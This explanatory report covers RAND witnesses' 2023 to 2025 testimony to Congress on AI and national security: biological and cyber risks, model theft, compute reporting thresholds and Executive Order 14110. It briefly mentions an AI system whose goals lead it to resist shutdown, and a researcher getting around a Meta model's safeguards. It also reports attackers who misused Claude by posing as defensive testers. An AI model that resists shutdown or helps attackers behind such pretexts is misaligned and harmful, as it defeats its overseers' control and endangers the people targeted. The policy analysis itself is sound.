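# RAND's testimony to Congress on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2025

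## Who testified for RAND, and before which committees?

Between February 2023 and March 2025, three people from RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, testified six times before committees of the US Congress about advanced artificial intelligence and national security. They warned that AI could help people make biological and cyber weapons and that rivals could steal it. The last to testify added that AI might one day act on its own. They also said that the government should know about the largest AI projects, developers should test their systems before release, sellers of synthetic DNA should check their orders, and the United States should control where the most advanced chips go.

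Several of these ideas appeared soon afterwards in a presidential order on AI, but it is hard to tell why. The testimony may have persuaded someone, RAND staff may have helped to write the policy by another route, or RAND and the government may both have taken up ideas already circulating in Washington. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of who the witnesses were, whom they spoke to and what kind of document they left behind.

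### RAND and its witnesses

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified to the Senate in March 2023, when RAND had worked on US national security for 75 years. He told senators that RAND managed four federally funded research and development centres, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). These centres are permanent research bodies that a department pays for and a private organisation runs, which gives the department analysts who know its business but aren't civil servants. Matheny added in June that RAND's four are "study and analysis" centres (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), so they mostly produce advice. RAND is therefore outside the government but close to it, and two of the committees that heard its witnesses, Senate Armed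 Services and Senate Homeland Security, oversee the departments that pay for the centres.

Matheny gave four of the six statements. He became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, after leading White House policy on technology and national security, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation. In his testimony, he lists posts at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a seat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and jobs as assistant director of national intelligence and director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. In *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) adds that the Senate Intelligence Committee appointed him to the commission. His statements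 don't mention that he was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had followed a similar path at a lower rank. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) lists posts as assistant director for technology competition and risks at the White House, director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and programme manager at IARPA, where his portfolio included AI, biosecurity and forecasting.

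Jim Mitre had worked in the Department of Defense for over a decade, where his responsibilities included defence strategy and strategic analysis, according to his biography in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). At RAND he was the first director of Global and Emerging Risks, the division that studies large-scale threats to security.

So all three knew the executive branch from the inside, and Matheny and Alstott had served in three of the same institutions. This background is a good reason to take their advice on how government works seriously, but also a reason not to count the six statements as six independent assessments. Matheny reused text freely. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), his April statement to the Armed Services subcommittee, repeats almost word for word his March list of reasons why AI is awkward for security agencies: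 private firms build it, it moves faster than policy, the experts work in industry, and harmless use looks much like harmful use. He changed the advice to suit the department each committee oversaw. Alstott notes that his statement builds on Matheny's.

### Six appearances

| Date | Witness | Committee | Title of the hearing | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2023 | Matheny | House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Open panel meeting with leaders of research organisations | Synthetic biology and AI as problems for the intelligence agencies |
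| March 8, 2023 | Matheny | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities | AI, national security and US competitiveness |
| April 19, 2023 | Matheny | Senate Armed Services Committee, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity | The state of artificial intelligence and machine learning applications to improve Department of Defense operations | What the Defense Department could do about AI |
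| June 22, 2023 | Matheny | House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | Making AI safe and trustworthy |
| September 19, 2023 | Alstott | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight | Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security | Oversight of powerful AI, and its link with biosecurity |
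| March 25, 2025 | Mitre | Senate Armed Services Committee, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity | Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities | Artificial general intelligence as a security problem |

The February event differs slightly from the rest because RAND (2023) described it as a presentation at an open panel meeting and published the text as an article.

Every RAND witness testified alongside others. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) records that Matheny testified in April with Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military. In June he testified with a group that included a venture capitalist and the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published AI models. Dewey Murdick, by then executive director of the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded,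 testified with Matheny in June and with Alstott in September. Despite their common background, they did not all hold the same views, and Murdick told the September hearing that chatbots might matter less to would-be makers of bioweapons than people feared.

A committee may invite a witness without endorsing them, and ordinary politics can affect who is invited. At the March 2023 hearing, Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman, explained that staff of both parties had interviewed each of the three witnesses, as they do for every hearing. Ron Johnson, a Republican, complained that Peters had kept out a fourth, the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who wanted to appear by video, and said Republicans would stay away in protest. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records this exchange in its opening pages, but it also lists Johnson and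 one other Republican among the senators present.

Only two senators, Mike Rounds and Jacky Rosen, attended the hearing where Mitre testified, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Rounds said they had just come from a closed session with US Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices, so the public testimony was only part of what they heard that afternoon.

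Benjamin Boudreaux, another RAND researcher, testified about AI to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee on the same day in June 2023 that Matheny spoke to the House Science Committee. His statement mentions large language models only in passing and does not discuss catastrophic risk. *Ensuring That Government Use of Technology Serves the Public* (Boudreaux, 2023) is about the government's own use of face recognition, mobile phone tracking and social media analysis. Drawing on RAND research for the Department of Homeland Security, Boudreaux, a philosopher by training and a former State Department officer, asked agencies to respect privacy and civil liberties, examine each use closely, and find out what the public thinks.

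Alstott and Mitre testified eighteen months apart, but that gap does not establish that RAND stopped testifying about frontier AI in 2024. RAND witnesses still appeared before Congress that year, including one who testified on opioids on April 16 before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (RAND, 2024). RAND's series also includes testimony to state legislatures, commissions and review panels, and a statement on AI, biology or chips could have gone to any of them.

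From September to December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held nine private "AI Insight Forums", arguing that committee hearings alone were not enough. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists nobody from RAND among the participants in the second to ninth forums, even for the sessions on national security and "doomsday scenarios". The first forum, on September 13, brought together 22 people, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Six days later, Senator Maggie Hassan opened her questions to RAND's Alstott with a story an AI researcher had told senators at that forum about getting around the safeguards on one of Meta's models.

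### What a statement to Congress is worth

Testimony has several parts, which do not always match. A witness submits a written statement, which the committee prints in its record. At the hearing the witness reads or summarises it, usually in about five minutes, and then answers questions. Members may send further questions afterwards. According to the table of contents of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Matheny's written statement for the June 2023 hearing takes up five pages and his later written answers about eleven, so most of what he submitted in writing is in the answers.

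The spoken testimony tends to be less precise than the written statements. In writing, Alstott proposed that security duties should begin with models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that suppliers should screen synthetic genetic fragments longer than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) shows that, when speaking, he referred instead to models several times larger than any yet made and to "a threshold length". That is reasonable when addressing senators, but it gives someone drafting a bill no figures to use. Mitre cut more, omitting from his opening remarks a passage in his written statement that describes an AI whose goals give it a reason to resist being turned off.

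Alstott testified under oath, as the Homeland Security committee requires.

The five statements in RAND's testimony series also carry the same two footnotes. The first attributes the opinions to the author alone, not to RAND or the sponsors of its research. This protects both sides, since a witness may recommend something that the Defense Department, which pays for three of the centres, does not want. In the second, RAND describes the "rigorous and exacting" quality checks for its research publications, then adds, "This testimony is not a research publication". RAND says its witnesses routinely draw on its research, but a reader cannot assume that reviewers tested each claim as they would have for a RAND report.

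The testimony is most safely read as the considered views of well-placed individuals, with "RAND told Congress" as shorthand for that. The distinction matters most where a claim is strong and its support is thin. Alstott wrote that existing AI models could assist nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, but he cited no study for it. Mitre had more support, because he condensed a paper that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published through RAND the month before. He also told the senators what "our work" at RAND had revealed, which sits oddly with the first footnote.

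### The technical vocabulary

Most of the witnesses' proposals apply to a stage in making an AI model, so the terms are easiest to learn in that order. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Making one requires a computing cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that can work on a single job. That job is the training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months and produces the model. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, or single arithmetic steps. The figure in Alstott's statement, 10^26, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

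A training run produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the witnesses treat theft as a security problem as well as a commercial one. Alstott made the same point about deliberate release, saying that once a developer publishes a whole model online, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped".

The safeguards include red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Know-your-customer checks, a term from banking, require a seller to establish who a customer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. The witnesses wanted these checks for companies that rent out computing power and companies that make DNA to order. Gene synthesis screening means checking DNA or RNA orders for dangerous sequences, and checking the people who place them. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods, here AI chips and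 the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. On-chip controls are features built into the chips that would limit, locate or report their use.

Mitre defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Loss of control, another term needed to follow his testimony, means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and that the operators cannot correct or stop it.

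### From a recommendation to a binding rule

A recommendation made in testimony binds nobody until someone puts it into a legal instrument. The type of instrument determines whom the recommendation binds and how long it is likely to last.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, but only under powers granted by the Constitution or an existing law, and a successor can cancel it with a signature. An agency rule can bind companies directly if a law authorises the agency to make it. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final text, and repealing a rule requires much the same steps. A statute needs the approval of both houses of Congress and, unless they override a veto, the president's signature. Statutes are the hardest of the three to get and to undo. Sponsors of technology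 measures often attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law.

RAND's witnesses sometimes proposed steps that required no new legislation. In April 2023, for example, Matheny asked the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. He also asked the department to require customer checks in its contracts with cloud companies. An adviser with friends in the executive branch can also influence policy without a hearing, which is partly why the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to ask about RAND's role in drafting the president's order on AI.

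President Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, six weeks after Alstott's hearing. It instructed federal agencies and used the Defense Production Act to require reports from private companies. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, nine weeks before Mitre testified before Rounds and Rosen.

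## Why did the witnesses say that AI threatened national security?

In 2023, Matheny argued that the US government's usual ways of handling technologies that can help someone build a weapon would work poorly for AI. The government has long classified work on such technologies, licensed their export and monitored foreign laboratories. He made this argument to the Senate Homeland Security committee in March and to an Armed Services subcommittee in April. In June, he made a different argument to the House Science Committee, that there would be a market for safe AI.

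### Why AI is awkward for security agencies

In his April statement, Matheny listed his reasons in four bullet points but did not say what followed from each. He explained most of that in his recommendations and his answers to senators.

Private companies often develop AI outside the arrangements through which the government controls defence technology. The Pentagon can classify a new bomber's design, vet the engineers and forbid foreign sales because it pays for the bomber, but a company that builds a chatbot for the public doesn't need the Pentagon's money. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), a transcript of the April hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt gives Google as an example. He complains that it left Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, on ethical grounds while running an AI research centre in Beijing,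 which it closed in 2021.

Matheny saw purchasing as leverage that the government still had. He told Senator Peters in March that if federal agencies bought only systems that met safety standards, companies would find it made business sense to bring all their systems up to the same standard. He conceded that the government would not be the main buyer, which weakens the idea because a company with enough private customers can do without federal ones.

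AI also advances faster than policy. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the April hearing, said that the internet dated from 1983 but Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, came only in 1996. Congress had been arguing about it ever since. A rule written for today's uses of AI may therefore miss later ones. In June the Science Committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked whether agencies should regulate AI use by use, as the Department of Transportation can set benchmarks for self-driving cars. Matheny replied that with the largest models nobody may know enough in advance to list the uses, so developers should have to test the models themselves. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, preferred to treat AI like other software and regulate its final uses.

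Matheny and Delangue disagreed about the main source of danger. Matheny was thinking mainly of models that can do things like write effective malware. Anybody who has a copy of such a model can misuse it, and no particular agency regulates that use. Delangue was thinking mainly of the much larger number of ordinary uses, such as scoring mortgage applications. A scoring tool does harm through the way a bank uses it, so a banking regulator can deal with it.

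Most of the expertise to assess AI models is in private firms, and the government has rarely used it for national security. An agency that wants to know whether a model is dangerous may therefore have to ask the company that made it. In March Senator Rosen quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had called the shortage of talent the "single greatest inhibitor" to the government's use of AI in national security. Matheny suggested bringing in outside experts temporarily. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets agencies do this with academics and others, and some outside advisers can keep their private jobs. He also wanted security clearances for leading experts, along with checks on conflicts of interest. Such conflicts could arise when an adviser paid by an AI company has to judge its products or a rival's.

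Matheny's last reason was that AI lacks the "intelligence signatures" that separate benign from malicious use. A signature is a trace that lets an agency recognise an activity, as it might recognise a missile silo in a satellite photograph. A computing cluster training a model to design medicines looks much the same from outside as one training a model to design poisons. In March Matheny went further, saying it was also hard to tell deliberate misuse from an accident or to say with confidence who was responsible. He gave Peters the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said such tools could transform medicine but could also help someone develop a new pathogen.

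If analysts can't tell an AI project's purpose from its appearance, they have to study what goes into it. Matheny therefore asked the Defense Department to help the intelligence agencies learn more about foreign AI organisations, including their infrastructure, investments, suppliers and staff. His requests that US companies report large projects and check their customers follow the same reasoning.

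These four observations are hard to dispute, and the other witnesses made little attempt to do so. They show that the government would cope badly with a dangerous AI system, but not how likely such a system is or how much damage it could do.

Shyam Sankar of Palantir agreed in April that private firms led and the government lagged, but he gave quite different advice. He said the Pentagon should buy and use AI much faster. He had visited Ukraine that February and seen its forces adopt new software in days, which can take the United States years. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that nobody could yet run a leading language model on a secret US network, so he could sell the insurer AIG more advanced AI than he could bring to the Army. He wanted at least 5 percent of the defence budget to go on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries".

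Palantir stood to gain from this, but Sankar also made a serious argument about safety. He welcomed regulation, and thought the department would learn what to regulate only by using AI systems and trying to break them. He said that models seemed magical on familiar tasks but became "moronic" just outside them, and that no one would find those limits without trying. Matheny also wanted people to try to break the models, but before release. Sankar's approach of learning through use seems reasonable for a system whose worst failure is a bad recommendation to an analyst, but much less so for a model that strangers can use to write malware.

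### The dangers he named, and the ones already in court

Matheny warned in March of new cyber weapons, large disinformation campaigns and engineered pathogens. The cyber warning got the fullest discussion. When Senator Hassan asked what AI meant for hospitals and electric grids, Matheny answered that people had noticed that language models could write poems and stories, but their ability to write computer code might matter more for security. If the trend continued, he said, many more people, with much less skill, might be able to carry out attacks that only states could mount at the time. He said the same tools could also strengthen defence, and he didn't know whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

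In June, Representative Deborah Ross observed that people often spot fraudulent emails by their bad spelling, which AI can easily correct. Matheny agreed that current cybersecurity standards were not ready. He also went further than his earlier forecast, saying that AI might one day produce cyber weapons at a scale that even state programmes could not match.

Senator Alex Padilla, a former elections administrator, asked how to prepare for propaganda that is harder to detect. Matheny said that AI could cut the cost of disinformation campaigns and increase their speed and volume. He proposed watermarks, which are hidden marks showing that a machine produced a text or recording, and research into forensic methods for spotting machine-made material that lacks them. He told Senator Kyrsten Sinema that both were necessary because some producers will not take part in a watermarking scheme. Those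 producers presumably include the people most likely to spread disinformation.

Matheny was careful to describe most of these threats as possibilities, but he offered little evidence for them. The three outside references in his April statement concern the US lead in AI, China's plan to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese and Russian work on military AI. None of them supports the claim in his first recommendation that AI could automate the development of cyber weapons.

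The two witnesses who testified with Matheny in March had more evidence because they described harm that had already happened. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, described a system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It wrongly labelled up to 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent. The state took money from their wages and bank accounts, drove some of them into bankruptcy, and paid the victims millions of dollars after years of litigation. She also described hiring software that marked down women's CVs. A reporter who answered an automated job interview in German was still rated a 73 percent match for the job.

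Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, explained why such failures can go unnoticed. A machine-learning system learns its procedure from data, so its makers often can't say how it works or when it will fail. If an opaque system wrongly classifies a tissue scan as free of cancer, the doctor may have no way to detect the error. He wanted Congress to require government and private companies to test their systems, protect against discrimination, limit their use of personal data, and provide human supervision.

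Peters closed the March hearing by asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Venkatasubramanian replied that it didn't keep him up at night, and that he worried about people going to jail because of a software error. "The new tech is like the old tech, just supercharged," he said, so rules for present harms would adapt to later ones. Givens likewise thought the government had to get the fundamentals right first. Matheny said he didn't know how near AGI was.

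Venkatasubramanian's claim is persuasive for systems that fail. Better testing of the Michigan program would have helped its victims, and similar testing should help with larger models. The claim is less persuasive for the cases that worried Matheny, in which a system does exactly what a criminal or hostile state intends. An audit for racial bias would not stop a hacker, just as Matheny's proposals for checking who rents large amounts of computing power would not have helped a claimant in Michigan. The three witnesses agreed more about methods than about dangers, since all of them wanted the government to buy only systems that met proper standards and saw a role for outside scrutiny.

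### Theft, and the question of a pause

At the Senate Armed Services Committee's April hearing, Matheny warned that others might steal and misuse technology that Americans had built for good purposes. He was answering Manchin, who had asked what Congress could learn from its failure to set rules for the internet. Later, when Schmitt asked each witness what kept him up at night, Matheny named the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons against which the country has no reliable defence. He said that in "the most likely scenario" the models behind these weapons would be stolen from the United States or built with US technology, chips and chipmaking equipment.

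The witnesses reasoned that if the United States has the best models and controls much of the technology for making them, a dangerous model in foreign hands probably depends in part on American work. Security at US laboratories and control over US exports are therefore the first line of defence. Senator Rounds was more worried that a rival would pull ahead of the United States, but in Matheny's scenario a rival could do great harm while still behind.

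Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, doubted at the same hearing that protecting models would work for long. He said knowledge spreads through academic papers and theses, so secrecy would only delay rivals. He thought the United States should rely on its data, which rivals would find harder to copy. Matheny could accept most of this and still want the delay. He defended the October 2022 export controls, arguing that they could at least delay China's access to advanced computing.

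Rounds had started the discussion of a pause. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Rounds thought it was more dangerous to stop while competitors continued, and asked whether anyone could expect them to join. Matheny said that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible". He was also unsure what the United States would do with a pause, and whether democracies could use one to set norms for the technology. Sankar asked what would be different by the end of the six months. Lospinoso feared that the country would give up both its lead in AI and its influence over the ethics of AI.

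Matheny's reply follows from his point about intelligence signatures. If outsiders can't tell what a training run is for, they will struggle to catch a country that breaks an agreement. But to check a pause on the largest training runs, they would only need to know whether such runs were happening. In March Matheny had suggested tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for, which might make a pause somewhat easier to check. That tracking would still depend on inspections or chip records that China would have to accept, so his pessimism was reasonable, though "close to impossible" was perhaps too strong.

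A few minutes later, Matheny told Schmitt that the strongest argument for a pause was that US laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together" so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. This argument did not involve an agreement, and it somewhat weakens Rounds's case, because building faster also helps a rival if the rival can copy whatever an American company builds. Matheny did not go on to recommend a pause, and asked instead for cybersecurity requirements in government contracts.

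Events since then support parts of the scenario. Foreign developers were building strong models with US technology, although making a weapon would take much more than a strong model. For example, DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled US investors in January 2025, had reported training the underlying model on 2,048 H800 chips from Nvidia, an American firm.

Attacks reported in November 2025 came closer to what Matheny feared. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers used Claude through Anthropic's own service, so they had no need to steal the model, and they passed their work off as defensive testing.

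Matheny left this route out of his account of the most likely scenario, but in the same April statement he recommended that defence contracts require AI developers to check who their customers were. The Anthropic case suggests that these checks deserved as much attention as preventing theft, and that they are hard to do well because a capable spy can pose as a respectable customer.

### Safety as a selling point

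The Science Committee does not oversee the armed forces, and Lucas opened its June hearing by asking how Congress could support innovation in the national interest. Matheny repeated much of his earlier advice but gave a different reason for it. His opening remarks did not mention the four features or cyber and biological weapons. The weapons came up only when members asked about publishing research and about cybersecurity.

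He compared AI with early aviation and pharmaceuticals. In both industries, he said, government standards and testing had led to safer products that won consumers' trust, and that trust had helped American firms lead the market. He said the same could happen with AI, and that many AI firms wanted government oversight because it was good for their business. He also warned that a major accident or misuse of AI in the United States could destroy the country's lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power.

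Matheny had made an early form of this argument in March, when Sinema asked whether American values were an asset in the competition with China. He said they were, because they attracted foreign scientists and allies. The United States and China each accounted for about 25 percent of the world's spending on research and development. Counting allies raised the American share to about 65 percent and left China's unchanged.

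The best support for the June version came from another witness, Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had led work on responsible AI at Twitter and the consultancy Accenture. She said that brakes help people drive faster. When the large companies she advised decided against an AI system, she said, 99 percent of the time it was because they could not trust or predict what it would do, or did not know whether it might break the law. Clear rules would have shown them where they could safely innovate. Matheny liked the line about brakes and repeated it when Representative Yadira Caraveo, a doctor, asked about AI in medicine. Chowdhury's figure comes from one consultant's experience with businesses that buy AI systems, so it is weak evidence about the public.

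OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, although no US law had required the product to pass a government safety test. This suggests that consumers adopt a useful product without waiting for official reassurance that it is safe. Such reassurance probably matters more to hospitals, banks and airlines, which answer for the mistakes of the systems they buy.

The nuclear comparison only partly supports Matheny's argument. The United States already had a federal regulator with powers to license and inspect reactors when the Three Mile Island plant suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, and that oversight did not preserve public trust. But France went on building reactors through the 1980s, which fits his claim that an accident can make one country lose its lead while others carry on.

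Representative Brian Babin raised the standard objection that excessive regulation drives growth overseas. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown, who testified beside Matheny, gave the example of satellites. When the United States restricted satellite dealings with China, Japanese and European firms developed technology free of American parts and rules, and took a larger share of the market. This is evidence against badly designed export restrictions more than against safety testing, so it is more relevant to Matheny's other advice than to his argument that day. But Murdick also said that China was "not 10 feet tall" and that fear of it should not deter Congress from overseeing the industry.

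Another worry was that oversight might benefit large companies. Shahin Farshchi, an investor at Lux Capital, said that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon already dominated the supply of computing power. Large firms can absorb the cost of a safety regime more easily than small ones. An established company that asks for regulation because it is "good for business" may partly want to keep out competitors.

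Among the other witnesses, Matheny disagreed most sharply with Delangue, over openly published models. Delangue's company hosted more than 200,000 of them. He argued that openness lets outsiders find faults, prevents a few large companies from controlling AI, and had put the United States ahead. He pointed out that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design that researchers had described in a freely available paper. Representative Ted Lieu was happy with open research but wondered how America could stay ahead if competitors could copy the finished models.

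Matheny's position changed with the audience. In March he told Senator Richard Blumenthal only that possible misuse was a reason to be especially cautious about publishing large language models. In April, before the Senate Armed Services Committee, he called for a licensing regime that would let the government forbid developers from freely sharing models worldwide if the models were above a certain size and capability. When Babin raised the subject in June, Matheny asked that developers of the largest models test them before publication. Delangue answered that secrecy was slowing the United States down more than China.

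## How would the government have learned of large training runs?

Officials can only ask for tests of the largest models if they know who is building them, and in 2023 no US law required developers to tell the government. Matheny and Alstott wanted the government to find out by monitoring hardware. A developer can keep an algorithm secret, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips running for weeks, and somebody has to sell those chips, house them and supply them with power.

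Together, their proposals would have worked roughly like this. A company that builds a large enough computing cluster tells the government about the cluster. If the company rents it out, it identifies any customer who wants to run a very large computation. A developer reports any training run above a certain size and protects the model weights from theft during and after training. Officials then know which few projects to examine for dangers.

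### How the proposal hardened

In March 2023 Matheny asked national security organisations to treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure, because someone could steal or subvert it. He asked them only to "consider requirements for tracking" the hardware and its use, without giving a size threshold or citing a law.

In his April statement, Matheny asked the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a measure of its size. He offered the figures as examples.

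The Pentagon would require the customer checks through its contracts. A cloud company that wanted the Pentagon's business would have to agree to screen all its customers before they trained large models, including customers with no connection to the military. AI developers with defence contracts would have to know their customers and have strong cybersecurity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022, so one contract clause could have covered much of the cloud market. It would not have covered companies that rented their chips only to private customers.

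In June Matheny gave the House Science Committee almost the same list. He extended the contract conditions from the Defense Department to the whole federal government and changed 10^27 "bit operations" to 10^26 "operations". He also left out the Defense Production Act, so the reporting duty no longer had a stated legal basis.

Alstott went furthest, in September. He raised the size of a reportable cluster to more than 10,000 advanced chips, removed the parameter count, and replaced the contract conditions with general requirements. Every cluster of that size would need adequate cybersecurity and a process for checking anyone who might be using it to train a powerful AI. Anyone using more than 10^26 operations to make a model would have to maintain "responsible security procedures". This duty would cover people who handled the hardware as well as those who handled the code, which is sensible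 because a technician with server access may be able to copy the weights as easily as a programmer. Over six months the duties had become much stricter, but they would have applied to fewer companies.

### What the thresholds amount to

Matheny's move from 10^27 to 10^26 was probably not a tenfold tightening, because the two figures seem to be in different units. A chip can do more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits, which are less precise, but a plain count of operations treats low- and high-precision arithmetic alike. One correction is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in the numbers they handle. The US export rules of October 2022 rated chips this way, and Matheny seems to have used the same kind of unit for one of his figures, although he did not define it.

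On that reading, 10^27 bit operations equal 10^27 ÷ 16, or about 6 × 10^25, operations on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training at the time, and 1.25 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers. The June figure falls between the two, so Matheny had most likely put the same threshold into simpler units.

The time needed for a run of 10^26 operations depends on the number of chips and their speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this estimate assumes that they achieve 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second each.

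| H100-class chips | Operations a second in practice | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 | almost 8 years |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | about 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | about 29 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times.

Matheny's chip threshold and his operations threshold therefore describe very different projects. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the operations threshold, and nobody would spend that long on one training run. In three months it would perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A low chip threshold does give earlier warning, and an owner can join small clusters into larger ones. But at a commonly reported price of around $30,000 a chip, 1,000 chips cost about $30 million, which a large university or a medium-sized company could afford. Alstott's 10,000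 chips would cost ten times as much and could finish the run in under ten months, so his two thresholds match far more closely.

The threshold of 100 billion parameters was the weakest of Matheny's three, and Alstott was right to leave it out. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters but took only about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, some three hundred times fewer than 10^26. Companies would have had to report models already three years behind the frontier.

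An American company that trained the model behind DeepSeek's R1 would have had to report to the government under Matheny's June scheme but not under Alstott's September one. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces with 2,048 chips. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter in use for each piece of text, or about 3.3 × 10^24 in total. The project was above Matheny's thresholds for chips and parameters but far below 10^26 operations, and it was below both of Alstott's thresholds. DeepSeek, as a Chinese company using its own chips, would not have had to report to the US government under either scheme.

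### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's October 2023 order set up a similar scheme (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). It covered companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

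The Secretary of Commerce was to use the Defense Production Act to make these companies report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Commerce could set and revise the technical thresholds, and the order supplied interim figures.

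| Scheme | Computing cluster | Training run | Parameters | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | over 1,000 chips | over 10^27 bit operations | over 100 billion | condition of defence contracts |
| Matheny, June 2023 | over 1,000 chips | over 10^26 operations | over 100 billion | condition of federal contracts |
| Alstott, September 2023 | over 10,000 chips | over 10^26 operations | none | required |
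| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^20 operations a second | over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | tens of billions, as part of the definition | reported |

The order's threshold for training runs was the one Matheny had given in June and Alstott in September, but its threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, was much higher than theirs. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify the number format, so its cluster threshold was between five and ten times Alstott's.

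The order's reporting threshold for clusters matches its threshold for training runs, because a cluster that size would need about a month to do 10^26 operations. A developer with 20,000 chips could do the same run in under five months without having to report the cluster, but it would still have to report the run. The government would therefore lose only the early notice that a chip count would have given it, before anyone had decided what to train.

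For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. These models tend to be small, but even a small one might help somebody design a pathogen. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the threshold in about three days. Neither witness had listed a separate biological threshold, even though Alstott devoted much of his statement to biosecurity.

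The order was much weaker than RAND's advice on theft, which was one of Matheny's main worries and the area where the two differed most. Alstott wanted developers to have good security, but the order only required them to describe the security they had. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server would have complied with section 4.2 by reporting that. The requirement still had some value, because officials could warn the company or take their business elsewhere, and few executives would want to sign such a report.

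The choice of law probably explains the difference. The part of the Defense Production Act that Commerce relied on lets the president demand information and inspect records and premises. It is much harder to read as a power to set security standards for a company that sells chatbots to the public.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

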